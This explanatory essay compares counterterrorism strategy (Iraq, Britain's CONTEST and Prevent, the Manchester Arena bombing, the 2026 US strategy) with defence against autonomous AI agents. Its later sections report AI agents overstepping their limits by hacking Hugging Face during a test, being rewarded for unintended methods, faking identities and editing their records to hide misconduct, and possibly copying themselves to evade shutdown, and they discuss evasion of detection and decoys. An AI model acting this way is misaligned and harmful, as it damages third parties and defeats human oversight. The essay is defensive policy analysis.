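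The invasion removed a brutal ruler and ended any chance that he would rebuild his weapons. Supporters also credit it with Libya's decision in December 2003 to give up its weapons programmes. But Libya had opened talks before the invasion, and in October 2003 the United States and its allies had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

British intelligence warned ministers in February 2003 that military action would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen and Paul Cruickshank later compared jihadist attacks before and after the invasion, up to 2006, and found that the yearly number of fatal attacks had risen about sevenfold. Much of the increase was in Iraq and Afghanistan, but fatal attacks elsewhere also rose by more than a third. The comparison cannot show how much of the rise elsewhere was caused by the war.

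The connection is clearer inside Iraq. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant, was there before the invasion, but he built his following by fighting the occupation and joined al-Qaeda in 2004. His organisation later became Islamic State. Syria's civil war and the Iraqi government's treatment of Sunni Muslims helped it grow, and by 2014 it controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria.

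## Combining the approaches: Britain's CONTEST and American strategy

In 2003, the year it joined the invasion of Iraq, the British government drew up CONTEST, a counterterrorism strategy with four parts. The definitions below follow the Home Office's *CONTEST 2023 Factsheet* (2023) and later official summaries.

| Part | Aim | In practice | Nearest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue | Stop attacks | Investigations by police and MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, then arrests and prosecutions | Preemption |
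| Prevent | Stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism | Mentoring and other help for people who may be drawn in | Earlier than preemption, since there may be no plot |
| Protect | Make attacks harder | Border checks, barriers, security at venues | Hardening |
| Prepare | Limit the harm from an attack | Emergency plans and joint exercises | Resilience |

The government kept the first version secret. It published a version in 2006, a year after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, and a much fuller one in 2009. The 2011 version separated Prevent from general work on community relations and extended it to every kind of terrorism. In the 2018 version, which followed a year in which attacks killed 36 people, the government promised to share more intelligence with local police and councils. The 2023 version, still in force, puts more emphasis on attackers who act without a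 group.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi set off a bomb in the foyer of the Manchester Arena as a concert ended, killing 22 people. A public inquiry under Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, reported in three volumes between 2021 and 2023 and found failures in all four parts of CONTEST.

MI5 had investigated Abedi for a few months in 2014 and closed his file, as it had those of many others. In 2018 the Home Secretary said the agencies had 3,000 active subjects of interest and another 20,000 people they had previously investigated, according to Fire Safety Matters. A routine search of closed files had picked out Abedi for another look, but the meeting to discuss him was scheduled for nine days after the attack.

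MI5 also received two pieces of intelligence about him in the months before the bombing, which its officers judged at the time not to concern terrorism. Saunders found that one officer had seen a possible security concern but had not reported it quickly enough. Faster action might have led investigators to the car where Abedi stored his explosives. Saunders called this a significant missed opportunity, though he could not say that acting faster would have prevented the attack. He also thought that Abedi should have been referred to Prevent in 2015 or 2016, but would probably not have cooperated.

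At the arena, Abedi waited in a part of the foyer that the security cameras did not cover. The foyer was outside the ticket barrier, so he did not have to pass a bag search. About fifteen minutes before the explosion, a father waiting for his daughter told a steward he was worried about the man with the large rucksack. The steward had no radio, and a colleague who had one could not get through to the control room and gave up. The colleague later said he had feared being called racist if he was wrong. No police officer was in the foyer, although one should have been. Saunders thought that if someone had challenged Abedi, he would probably still have set off the bomb, but fewer people would have died.

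The emergency services then failed to work together. The police officer in charge thought armed attackers might be at large and activated the plan for that, but did not tell the ambulance and fire services. Only three paramedics entered the foyer while casualties were there. Fire crews, who had stretchers and training for such attacks, took more than two hours to arrive. Bystanders carried injured people out on advertising boards and railings. The command post was overloaded, a problem that an exercise a year earlier had exposed and the police had not fixed.

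Saunders concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with better care, and that an eight-year-old girl, Saffie-Rose Roussos, had a remote chance. The other 20 had injuries that nobody could have treated in time. So better intelligence or venue security could have saved far more people in this attack than a better rescue. Rescue would matter more in a knife attack, where quick treatment can save many of the wounded.

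### Martyn's Law

Figen Murray, whose son Martyn Hett was killed in the Manchester Arena bombing, campaigned for a law requiring venues to plan for attacks. Parliament passed it in April 2025 as the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act. The government promised venues at least two years to prepare, so the duties should not begin before April 2027. The numbers and costs below are official estimates.

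| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People expected at one time | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| Premises | 154,600 | 24,300 |
| Main duties | Plans to evacuate people, move them to safety inside, lock the doors and warn them | The same plans, plus measures such as cameras, searches and barriers |
| Average yearly cost of each | £330 | £5,210 |

Large events with controlled entry are in the enhanced tier, while schools and places of worship stay in the standard tier whatever their size. The government first proposed a threshold of 100 people, but raised it after small venues objected to the cost.

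The total is about £178 million a year. Suppose an attack like the one in Manchester costs £1 billion, including injuries and disruption, and the law would stop a quarter of such attacks. The break-even probability is then £178 million ÷ (£1 billion × 0.25), or 71 per cent a year, which is about one attack every 17 months. Britain has had one bombing of a venue on that scale since 2005. If the loss were £2 billion and the law stopped half of the attacks, the break-even probability would fall to 18 per cent. The law therefore looks expensive unless it is very effective or its plans also save lives in fires and other emergencies. The standard tier is easier to justify because it covers most of the premises for less than a third of the cost.

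The Manchester Arena would be in the enhanced tier, and a duty to monitor the premises might have closed the gap in its camera coverage. But the arena already had cameras, stewards and police, and these measures failed because people did not use them properly. A written plan will not fix that unless the regulator checks how staff carry it out.

### How Prevent works

Since 2015, schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have had a legal duty to refer people they believe are susceptible to radicalisation. Police assess each referral and may close it, pass it to another service or send it to a Channel panel, where council staff, police, social workers and health workers discuss the case. The panel can offer a mentor, mental health care or help with education, any of which the person can refuse. England and Wales have 159 panels, according to the National Audit Office's *Reducing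 Radicalisation* (2026).

Referrals to Prevent reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, according to Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme. Bro Radio reported that this was a 39 per cent increase, and that the share taken on by Channel rose from about 10 to 18 per cent. Many of those referred had no clear ideology. Among those who did, the extreme right was the largest category (CNA's *UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme* (2026)).

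Some of the increase probably reflects what the country learned after the Southport attack. On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, stabbed three girls to death at a children's dance class and tried to kill ten other people. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, first at age 13, over his interest in school shootings and terrorist attacks. Police closed each referral without sending it to a Channel panel. An official review found that they had given too much weight to his lack of an ideology and the case should have gone forward.

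No one can know whether Channel would have changed him, since the last referral came three years before the attack. Acceptance into the programme does not guarantee that someone will be turned away from violence. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021, had been accepted by Channel as a teenager and left after a single session with a mentor.

The first phase of a public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford examined the failings in Rudakubana's case, and the second is considering how the wider system should change. The Children's Commissioner (2026), who represents children's interests in England, supports Prevent but argues that the system does not work for children fixated on violence without a clear ideology. The Commissioner found that in an earlier year, 79 per cent of 4,715 referrals of children went no further, and that those without a clear ideology were less likely to reach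 a Channel discussion.

Accepting more such children would make the programme less likely to miss another case like Southport, but would also bring in many children who will never hurt anyone. The National Audit Office found that panels were already discussing more borderline cases, which increases the risk that two councils will treat similar people differently. In September 2024 the government introduced a single assessment form for police and panels to make decisions more consistent (Home Office, 2026). In July 2026 it set up a cross-departmental taskforce to strengthen the programme (Civil Service World, *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme*, 2026).

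### Too much attention to Muslims, or too little?

Prevent Watch (2025) accuses the programme of stigmatising Muslims and putting lawful opinions under surveillance. The ethnicity figures give this charge some support. LBC reported that among people referred in the latest year whose ethnicity was recorded, 18 per cent were Asian and 8 per cent were black, about twice their shares of the population in the 2021 census. But only 52 per cent of referrals included ethnicity, which is a poor guide to religion. Asian and black Britons are also younger on average than white Britons, and more than half of those referred are children, so comparing people of the same age would probably show a smaller gap.

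William Shawcross made the opposite complaint in his official review, published in February 2023. He thought Prevent defined right-wing extremism too broadly and Islamism too narrowly. He noted that 80 per cent of live counterterrorism police investigations concerned Islamists, but only 22 per cent of Prevent referrals did, figures that The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* (2026) repeats. The two percentages need not match, because police investigate people who may be planning attacks, while teachers refer pupils who worry them, and someone already under investigation is unlikely to enter Channel. The gap could mean that teachers overlook Islamists, but it does not prove it.

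The government accepted all 34 of Shawcross's recommendations, The Independent reported, and said a year later that it had completed 30. Even so, the Islamist share of referrals fell again in the latest figures, although Channel took on more Islamist cases (Home Office, 2026). Ministers can tell panels what to prioritise, but they have much less control over whom teachers report. Shawcross's emphasis on ideology also fits the Southport case poorly, but it cannot have caused the mistakes there, because police closed Rudakubana's last referral two years before the review appeared.

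### Does Prevent work?

The evidence is thin. In 2018 the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises the government, examined projects meant to counter radicalisation and found most ineffective. Many had evaluated themselves and claimed success rates above 90 per cent, according to The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’*. The projects mainly served groups in places such as schools and youth clubs, so the result is weak evidence about individual support through Channel.

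The National Audit Office found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, but could not judge value for money in the usual way because nobody can show how many attacks the programme prevents. Prevent Watch (2026) overstated the auditors' conclusion when it announced that they had found "no evidence" that Prevent is effective. Its criticism that the Home Office has done little to evaluate Channel and has delayed some of its own research is better supported.

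An independent commission found that more than 90 per cent of the 58,000 people referred to Prevent since 2015 raised no counterterrorism concern (GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*). As with the FBI's assessments, it is unsurprising that few referrals raised a concern, and a child who gets help with another problem may have benefited. The harm to the others depends on what happens to their records, which is why the campaigners welcomed a call for the data protection regulator to audit how Prevent handles those records.

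### The American strategy of May 2026

The White House released its own counterterrorism strategy on 6 May 2026, the first since 2018. Its three priorities, in order, are drug cartels and gangs, jihadist groups, and violent left-wing extremists, whom the FBI was already pursuing under NSPM-7. The table compares it with the first Trump administration's strategy, using CONTEST's four parts.

| Part | 2018 | 2026 |
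|---|---|---|
| Pursue | Attack terrorists at their source and cut off their support | The main emphasis, with military strikes, arrests, sanctions and immigration enforcement |
| Prevent | A separate programme against radicalisation and recruitment | Counter-propaganda, but little else |
| Protect | Detailed steps on borders, plus the protection of infrastructure | No section of its own |
| Prepare | Better preparedness for attacks | No section of its own |

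The new document also lists offensive cyber operations among its tools (Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026)). SOF News' *U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy 2026* gives the strategy's nine headings, none of which concerns protecting targets or preventing radicalisation. A 16-page strategy need not cover everything, and the White House issued a separate resilience strategy in June, but there is no such substitute for prevention. Holmer (2026), in *The New US Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, found no reference to prevention, human rights or the United Nations, although the United States had spent two decades promoting prevention abroad.

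Sebastian Gorka, the White House counterterrorism director, justified putting cartels first by saying the government would not let them "kill Americans on a massive scale" (WNYC's *Trump's counterterrorism strategy makes targeting drug cartels the top priority*). Drugs do kill far more Americans than terrorists do. Gorka also favours having few priorities. Two months earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Sebastian Gorka*, he had argued that a government with a hundred and one priorities has none. He also expects allies to do more. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (2026) reports that he told Time it was untenable for one country to protect everyone.

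Bogan, Plitsas and colleagues disagreed about the cartels in *The future of US counterterrorism*. Bogan, a retired CIA officer, accepted that tracing money and mapping networks could work against groups that control territory and corrupt governments, but wanted more attention to diplomacy and Americans' demand for drugs. Marc Polymeropoulos, also a CIA veteran, called the change a mistake because that demand drives the trade and terrorism has no equivalent. Drug deaths are a good reason to give the problem priority, but they don't show that counterterrorism methods will reduce those deaths. Strikes on boats went ahead without any such evidence and had killed at least 191 people by May.

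The list of domestic threats is harder to defend. The administration says it is correcting its predecessor's political use of counterterrorism, and promises threat assessments based on reality. Yet its strategy omits both the far right and people who want to destroy society but have no settled ideology, the American counterpart of the cases that Prevent struggles to handle. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), a highly critical report from the Democratic minority, cites a count that attributes 16 of 74 American plots and attacks in 2025 to such nihilism, more than twice as many as to militant Islamism. The ideology was unknown in another 32, so the ranking is uncertain, but the count gives no reason to leave the category out.

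### Does a framework move money?

Funding is very uneven across CONTEST's four parts. The Week puts Prevent's budget at £38.7 million out of about £3 billion for counterterrorism, or 1.3 per cent. Counterterrorism policing receives more than £1 billion, mostly for Pursue, and the intelligence agencies' share is secret. No regular official breakdown covers all four parts.

Being a named part of CONTEST has not protected Prevent's funding either. Merrick (2026), in *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils*, reports that the Home Office halved what it gives councils for the programme while underspending its own budget. The auditors saw little justification for the underspending when local staff were under such pressure. For counterterrorism as a whole, the UK government (2023) wrote that its success in suppressing the worst threats had allowed it to move resources to other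 dangers. It based that shift on a judgement about risk and kept the four-part framework.

The United States made its decisions before it published its strategy. The boat strikes began eight months earlier. The homeland security office for preventing terrorism had already lost most of its staff, with only five people left by March 2026, according to the Senate committee's report. The 2027 budget would end the office's grants and cut the two main security grants for states and cities by a quarter. The Washington Institute's *A Counterterrorism Strategy Disconnected from the Terrorist Landscape* reports a similar fall in counterterrorism aid for other countries, from a request of $330 million for 2025 to $240 million for 2027.

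A government can also reassign counterterrorism staff without mentioning it in its strategy. Gorka denied that the government had diverted such staff to immigration enforcement. The Senate report describes an FBI order of May 2025 that affected 45 per cent of agents in the 25 largest field offices, and says the bureau moved some of them back to counterterrorism after the United States bombed Iran that June. If the report is right, Gorka's denial was wrong for at least part of the period.

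Laws have changed behaviour more than strategies have. The 2015 duty made teachers and doctors part of Prevent, and Martyn's Law will make venues together spend over four times Prevent's budget each year from their own funds. A named programme still gives auditors something definite to examine, as the National Audit Office did with Prevent. American legislators have less information. Congress has required yearly figures on domestic terrorism since 2019, which would let it compare the administration's priorities with the threat, but the last report came out in 2023.

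## How far autonomous AI agents resemble terrorist adversaries

Counterterrorism deals with human attackers, who need time to prepare, can be in only one place at once and risk prison or death. An autonomous AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no human direction. It shares only some of these limits, so only some of the lessons about hardening and preemption apply to it.

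How closely an AI agent resembles a terrorist adversary depends largely on who controls it. A directed agent attacks because people have told it to. An errant agent does harm that its operator did not intend. A self-sustaining agent would keep itself running under nobody's control. Directed and errant agents have both broken into real computer systems, but no one has discovered a self-sustaining agent.

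### Directed agents

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The Chinese state was probably behind it. AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by themselves, but people still commanded the campaign and were responsible for it. A government could in principle identify and punish those people.

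A year later, on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with model access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

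The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes similar attacks since at least October on government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure sectors around the world. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that a Trump administration executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

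The increase in attacks was recent. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Some of the later increase may reflect victims learning to recognise the work of agents.

### Errant agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it.

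OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as responsible on 21 July, 12 days after the intrusion began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI said its security team had also discovered the unusual activity. Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was the organisation best placed to act, but it looked at the evidence and judged it harmless, as the FBI had done when it closed its files on several people who later carried out attacks.

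The case was not unique. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

### Self-sustaining agents

To sustain itself, an agent would have to find computers to run on, pay for them or steal access, and avoid being shut down. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) cite research in which models showed the potential to do parts of this, such as copying out their own files and renting cloud computers. The three, who work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that such an AI could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile state, though they said this might be unlikely in the near term. Models have improved greatly since then.

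The July intrusion fell well short of this. OpenAI afterwards deactivated the research model that had done most of the work.

### Comparing the features

The table shows which approach each feature favours. Every entry is an inference, based on a few cases of directed and errant agents and no cases of self-sustaining ones.

| Feature | Directed agents | Errant agents | Self-sustaining agents |
|---|---|---|---|
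| Number of attackers | Preemption, aimed at the people in charge | Preemption by the operator | Hardening |
| Speed | Hardening | Hardening | Hardening |
| Copying | Hardening | Preemption by the operator | Hardening |
| Need for scarce inputs | Hardening, where open models are good enough | Preemption by the operator, who supplies the inputs | Control at the source |
| Traces left | Hardening | Preemption by the operator, who holds the records | Hardening |
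| Fear of punishment | Preemption, if police can identify anyone | Preemption by an operator who fears penalties | Hardening |
| Ability to learn | Hardening | Hardening | Hardening |

A terrorist group has to find and train each new member, so an arrest usually weakens it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 700 agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face. Stopping one of them would have achieved almost nothing if another copy could take its place. But all 700 belonged to one company, which could have stopped them all by ending the test. Preemption therefore looks much more promising against whoever runs the agents than against individual agents. A self-sustaining agent would have no operator, so defenders would have to find every copy. Identical copies share weaknesses, though, so a defence that stops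 one will probably stop the rest.

Autonomous AI agents can leave defenders less time to respond than terrorists do. In 2009 the FBI had time to follow Najibullah Zazi partly because he had to travel from Colorado to New York, whereas a cyberattack requires no travel. The Hugging Face intrusion was over in about four days, and identifying the models took three times as long, so defenders could not have stopped it by working out who was responsible after it began. The FBI now advises organisations to automate their first response and let staff review it afterwards.

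Agents need a capable model, computers, electricity and usually some accounts. For the attacks of autumn 2026 these were cheap, which makes them more like a terrorist's knives and vehicles than like plutonium. The most capable models are harder to obtain, because few companies have them and they run on large numbers of advanced chips. A self-sustaining agent would probably need a model of that quality and a steady supply of computing, so controlling those inputs could do more against it than against today's criminals. That advantage would shrink if open models became good enough to sustain such an agent, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

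Someone who plots alone leaves few traces before an attack, but police usually know who he is soon afterwards. AI agents tend to leave many traces, but these may not identify who is running them. The NCSC finds agents' activity noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, which showed what the agents had done but not whose they were. The FBI published more than 100 internet addresses linked to recent attacks, but cautioned that any of them may since have passed to an innocent user. Attackers also label their traffic with words such as "authorized" to make it look like a legitimate security test. A defender can block suspicious traffic without knowing who sent it, so these traces are more useful for hardening than for making arrests.

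OpenAI, by contrast, already had its own agents' records 12 days before the intrusion. The effort to identify who was responsible also ended when OpenAI came forward, which a hostile government would be unlikely to do.

**Learning.** A failed hijacker normally goes to prison or dies, whereas an agent can change a failed request and try again within seconds. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The Hugging Face intrusion succeeded even though most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed.

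Real attempts to exploit a flaw are not independent, because they all fail if the owner has removed it. Persistent attackers therefore make removing flaws more valuable, and checks that catch only some attempts less valuable. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, likewise attributed the danger to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

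Preemption should also have fewer side effects against agents than against people. Shutting down a program makes no martyrs, so it is unlikely to provoke the backlash that can follow a targeted killing. Shutting one down by mistake may interrupt someone's work, but it does not put an innocent person in prison. These advantages disappear when a government arrests the operators, searches customers' records or strikes at another state's computers.

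### Can an agent be deterred?

A threat of punishment works only on an adversary who notices it, weighs it against the expected gain and changes course. Generous and colleagues argue that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to respond this way. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have no effect on it. The Bush administration made much the same argument about terrorists in 2002.

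The argument is strongest for an agent that has already secured what it needs. Until then, it depends on other people's computers and electricity, and on accounts that companies can close. Defenders can cut these off whether or not the agent fears anything, just as a locked cockpit door stops a hijacker who is willing to die. This reply is convincing for an agent in one data centre, but weaker for one with copies in many countries, some of them running without the machine owners' knowledge.

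Generous and colleagues also assume that the uncontrolled AI would try to preserve itself. If so, the prospect of being shut down might influence it after all, although losing one copy would matter little if others survived. Both points are speculation, since there is no case to test them on.

People who direct agents can be deterred like other criminals if they expect to be caught, but so far they have little reason to expect it. Skinner reported that when the FBI issued its December warning, it announced no arrests or charges and named no culprits. Generous and colleagues feared that AI would make some attacks impossible to trace with confidence, which would also weaken deterrence between states.

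Deterrence against errant agents has to target the company that develops them. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The models themselves respond to training. Axios reported that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded them for using unintended methods, which can reinforce the habit. Correcting this resembles the Prevent part of Britain's counterterrorism strategy more than deterrence, although a developer has far more control over a model than a Prevent mentor has over a teenager.

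### The objection to "rogue" agents

Some researchers think the comparison with an enemy is misleading. After the July intrusion, headlines such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) suggested that the model had rebelled. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue", telling Scientific American in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the system had cheated to do what it was asked. Techdirt said that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it as human. A critic quoted by The National (2026) objected that talk of rogue models distracted from what OpenAI had done, for which she would have expected someone to go to prison.

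Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word in a limited sense. He saw no sign of malicious goals, but thought breaking into another company was clearly an unacceptable way to complete the task.

Sceptics of the comparison with terrorism are right about responsibility. An agent's errant behaviour is in some ways more like an accident at a chemical plant than a terrorist plot, and its operator has the same reason as the plant's owner to spend too little on safety. Regulation and liability address that underspending better than pursuing enemies does.

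Their objection matters less to the organisation under attack, which has to allow for deception whatever produced it. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent created false identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

A broader criticism comes from researchers who doubt that AI should be seen as an independent actor at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to visions of the future that treat AI almost as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that the technology will transform society, but expect people and organisations to set the pace. They want a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems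 pursue the right goals is only one part. They consider resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central.

Resilience is a good defence partly because it does not depend on knowing who the adversary is. A hospital that can treat patients without its computer network is safer from criminals, a company's failed experiment and an agent that nobody controls. Resilience does much less against theft, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, because backups cannot make stolen information secret again.

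## Defending against AI agents: hardening, control of inputs and interdiction

Interdiction, the nearest counterpart of preemption, means cutting off a hostile AI agent's accounts, computers or network connections. Unlike preparing for an attack, it requires defenders to find the agent first.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divide defence against agents that carry out cyberattacks into four layers. Recovery is not a separate layer. The last column matches each layer to an approach from counterterrorism.

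| Layer | Aim | Nearest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of AI tools that make such attacks possible | Control at the source |
| Defend | Harden targets and leave agents fewer ways in | Hardening |
| Detect | Identify hostile agents and learn how they work | The intelligence work behind preemption |
| Disrupt | Impose costs on hostile agents and disable them | Preemption |

### The case for putting detection first

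Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and companies to prioritize detection. Defenders cannot take down an attacker's servers or adapt to a new method until they notice the attack. Researchers also know very little about what agents' attacks look like, so governments cannot tell how large the threat is.

Detection also makes other barriers more useful against an attacker that keeps trying. Suppose an agent attacks one barrier repeatedly. Each attempt has a chance *s* of success, and after each failure there is a chance *d* that defenders notice the agent and expel it. Then

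chance of getting through = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (*s*) and nobody is watching, the agent eventually gets through. If defenders notice 1 per cent of failures, its chance of getting through falls to about 50 per cent, and its chance of passing three such barriers in a row is 13 per cent. If they notice 5 per cent of failures, these chances fall to 17 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling which also found that modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

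The example assumes that an expelled agent stays away. An operator who can start again from 100 new accounts would have about a 38 per cent chance of getting past all three barriers, even with the better detection. Defenders therefore have to expel the agent and also close the route it used.

Agents may also become harder to detect. They can rewrite their code as they run, and an operator can split an attack across several companies' models so that each request looks harmless. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which splitting the writing of malicious code between two models succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the models worked alone.

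The case for detection is strongest when attackers use new methods. It is weaker for the attacks of autumn 2026, which exploited known flaws that system owners could have fixed without detecting an attacker. Detection also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI found after its staff dismissed a warning in June.

### Hardening when every target is attacked at once

Most hardening against agents is ordinary computer security, such as fixing known flaws and separating important systems from the rest of a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts measures by what they do before, during and after a shock.

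| Function | Example against a cyberattack |
|---|---|
| Resist | Ask for a second proof of identity at login, and look regularly for weaknesses |
| Absorb | Divide the network, and shut down infected parts while backup systems keep essential work going |
| Recover | Rebuild from copies kept offline, without paying a ransom |
| Adapt | Report incidents to a body that can spread the lessons |

Bengio and colleagues call all four functions resilience, but in counterterrorism, resisting an attack is hardening, while absorbing it and recovering from it are resilience. The difference can affect whether people survive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study that linked ransomware attacks on hospitals to a 34 to 38 per cent rise in inpatient deaths.

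Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such measures work against AI risks in particular. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that preparing for unknown incidents is difficult. That favours measures such as offline backups, which help after almost any attack that destroys or locks data.

Displacement may also be a weaker objection to hardening when the attackers are AI agents. A terrorist group with few members has to choose a target, but an operator with enough computing power can attack every target at once.

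Suppose a criminal gang can attack 10 of 1,000 similar companies each month, and half its attacks succeed, so it breaks into five. If 500 companies then make themselves secure, the gang attacks the others and still breaks into five. Now suppose the gang uses agents that can attack all 1,000 companies each month. They break into 500 if no company is secure, and 250 if half are. Hardening now prevents 250 break-ins because the agents were already attacking every company and have no new targets to switch to. But the remaining 250 break-ins are still 50 times as many as the gang managed without agents.

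In Arce and Sandler's model, governments harden too much because each ignores the harm that diverted attackers do to its neighbours. If AI agents attack everyone, hardening one company does not divert attacks to others, and may even protect them by leaving attackers one fewer machine to launch attacks from. Companies are then more likely to spend too little on security than too much.

Some displacement would remain. Computing power costs money, so attackers still have reason to prefer easy targets, and they may switch methods, for example by deceiving staff instead of exploiting software. Simultaneous attacks also make it harder for victims to help each other. Specialists with the capacity to rescue five companies a month could not handle 250. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that the bodies that share warnings usually serve a single industry or country.

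### Guarding models and computing power

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies have one. Nuclear material is similar in that few plants can produce it, and the comparison suggests guarding the weights where companies make and keep them.

Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, though they knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. Companies could make some security improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years.

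The comparison with uranium fails in other ways. Stealing uranium leaves a gap in the stock, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. The thief can then make thousands of copies and send them abroad without passing a border detector. A government that recovers stolen uranium can be sure that nobody else has it, but if it recovers stolen weights, it can never be sure that no other copies exist.

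Capable open models are also already public, and users can remove their safeguards. In April 2026 the open model GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude 4.6, a closed model, on a test of analysing software flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

If that gap persists, guarding the best closed models will delay most attackers by about half a year, which helps only if defenders use the time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues praise Project Glasswing, which limits access to dangerous capabilities and meanwhile uses AI to look for flaws in important software.

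Computer chips are a better match for uranium because they are physical objects that a government can count. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares controls on advanced AI chips with those on nuclear material. But chips have far more legitimate uses than weapons-grade uranium does, and customers in another country can rent them without any chips crossing a border.

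Cloud companies could therefore check who rents large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers. The checks would be most useful against someone training a powerful model or running thousands of agents. They would miss many smaller attacks, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. A customer could also split a large order to avoid the checks. If companies check anyone who rents more than 1,000 chips, a customer who wants 10,000 can rent 500 from each of twenty companies. The companies would have to compare their customer lists to prevent this.

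### Identifiers, decoys and shared alerts

An organisation that receives a request from an AI agent often cannot tell whose agent sent it, or even that an agent did. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent identifiers, lasting digital credentials that an agent shows to each service it uses. The credential would include who runs the agent, which model it uses and what it may do. A trusted registry would issue, verify and cancel credentials.

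Suppose a hospital authorises an agent only to submit insurance claims. If the agent asks an insurer for other patients' files, the insurer can see that the agent has exceeded its authority and contact the hospital, since an attacker might have hijacked it.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that criminals who run their own models will mostly not give their agents identifiers. The main benefit of identifiers is that defenders can recognise legitimate agents and so have fewer unknown ones to examine. That works only if many agents carry identifiers and many services check them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with critical infrastructure, where attacks do great harm and regulators already have some power over owners.

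They also propose decoys designed to attract agents. A decoy might look like a poorly protected database, but contains nothing of value and records everything an intruder does. Because legitimate agents have little reason to open it, a visit is a much stronger sign of an attack than unusual behaviour on a busy network. However, a cautious agent might learn to recognise decoys.

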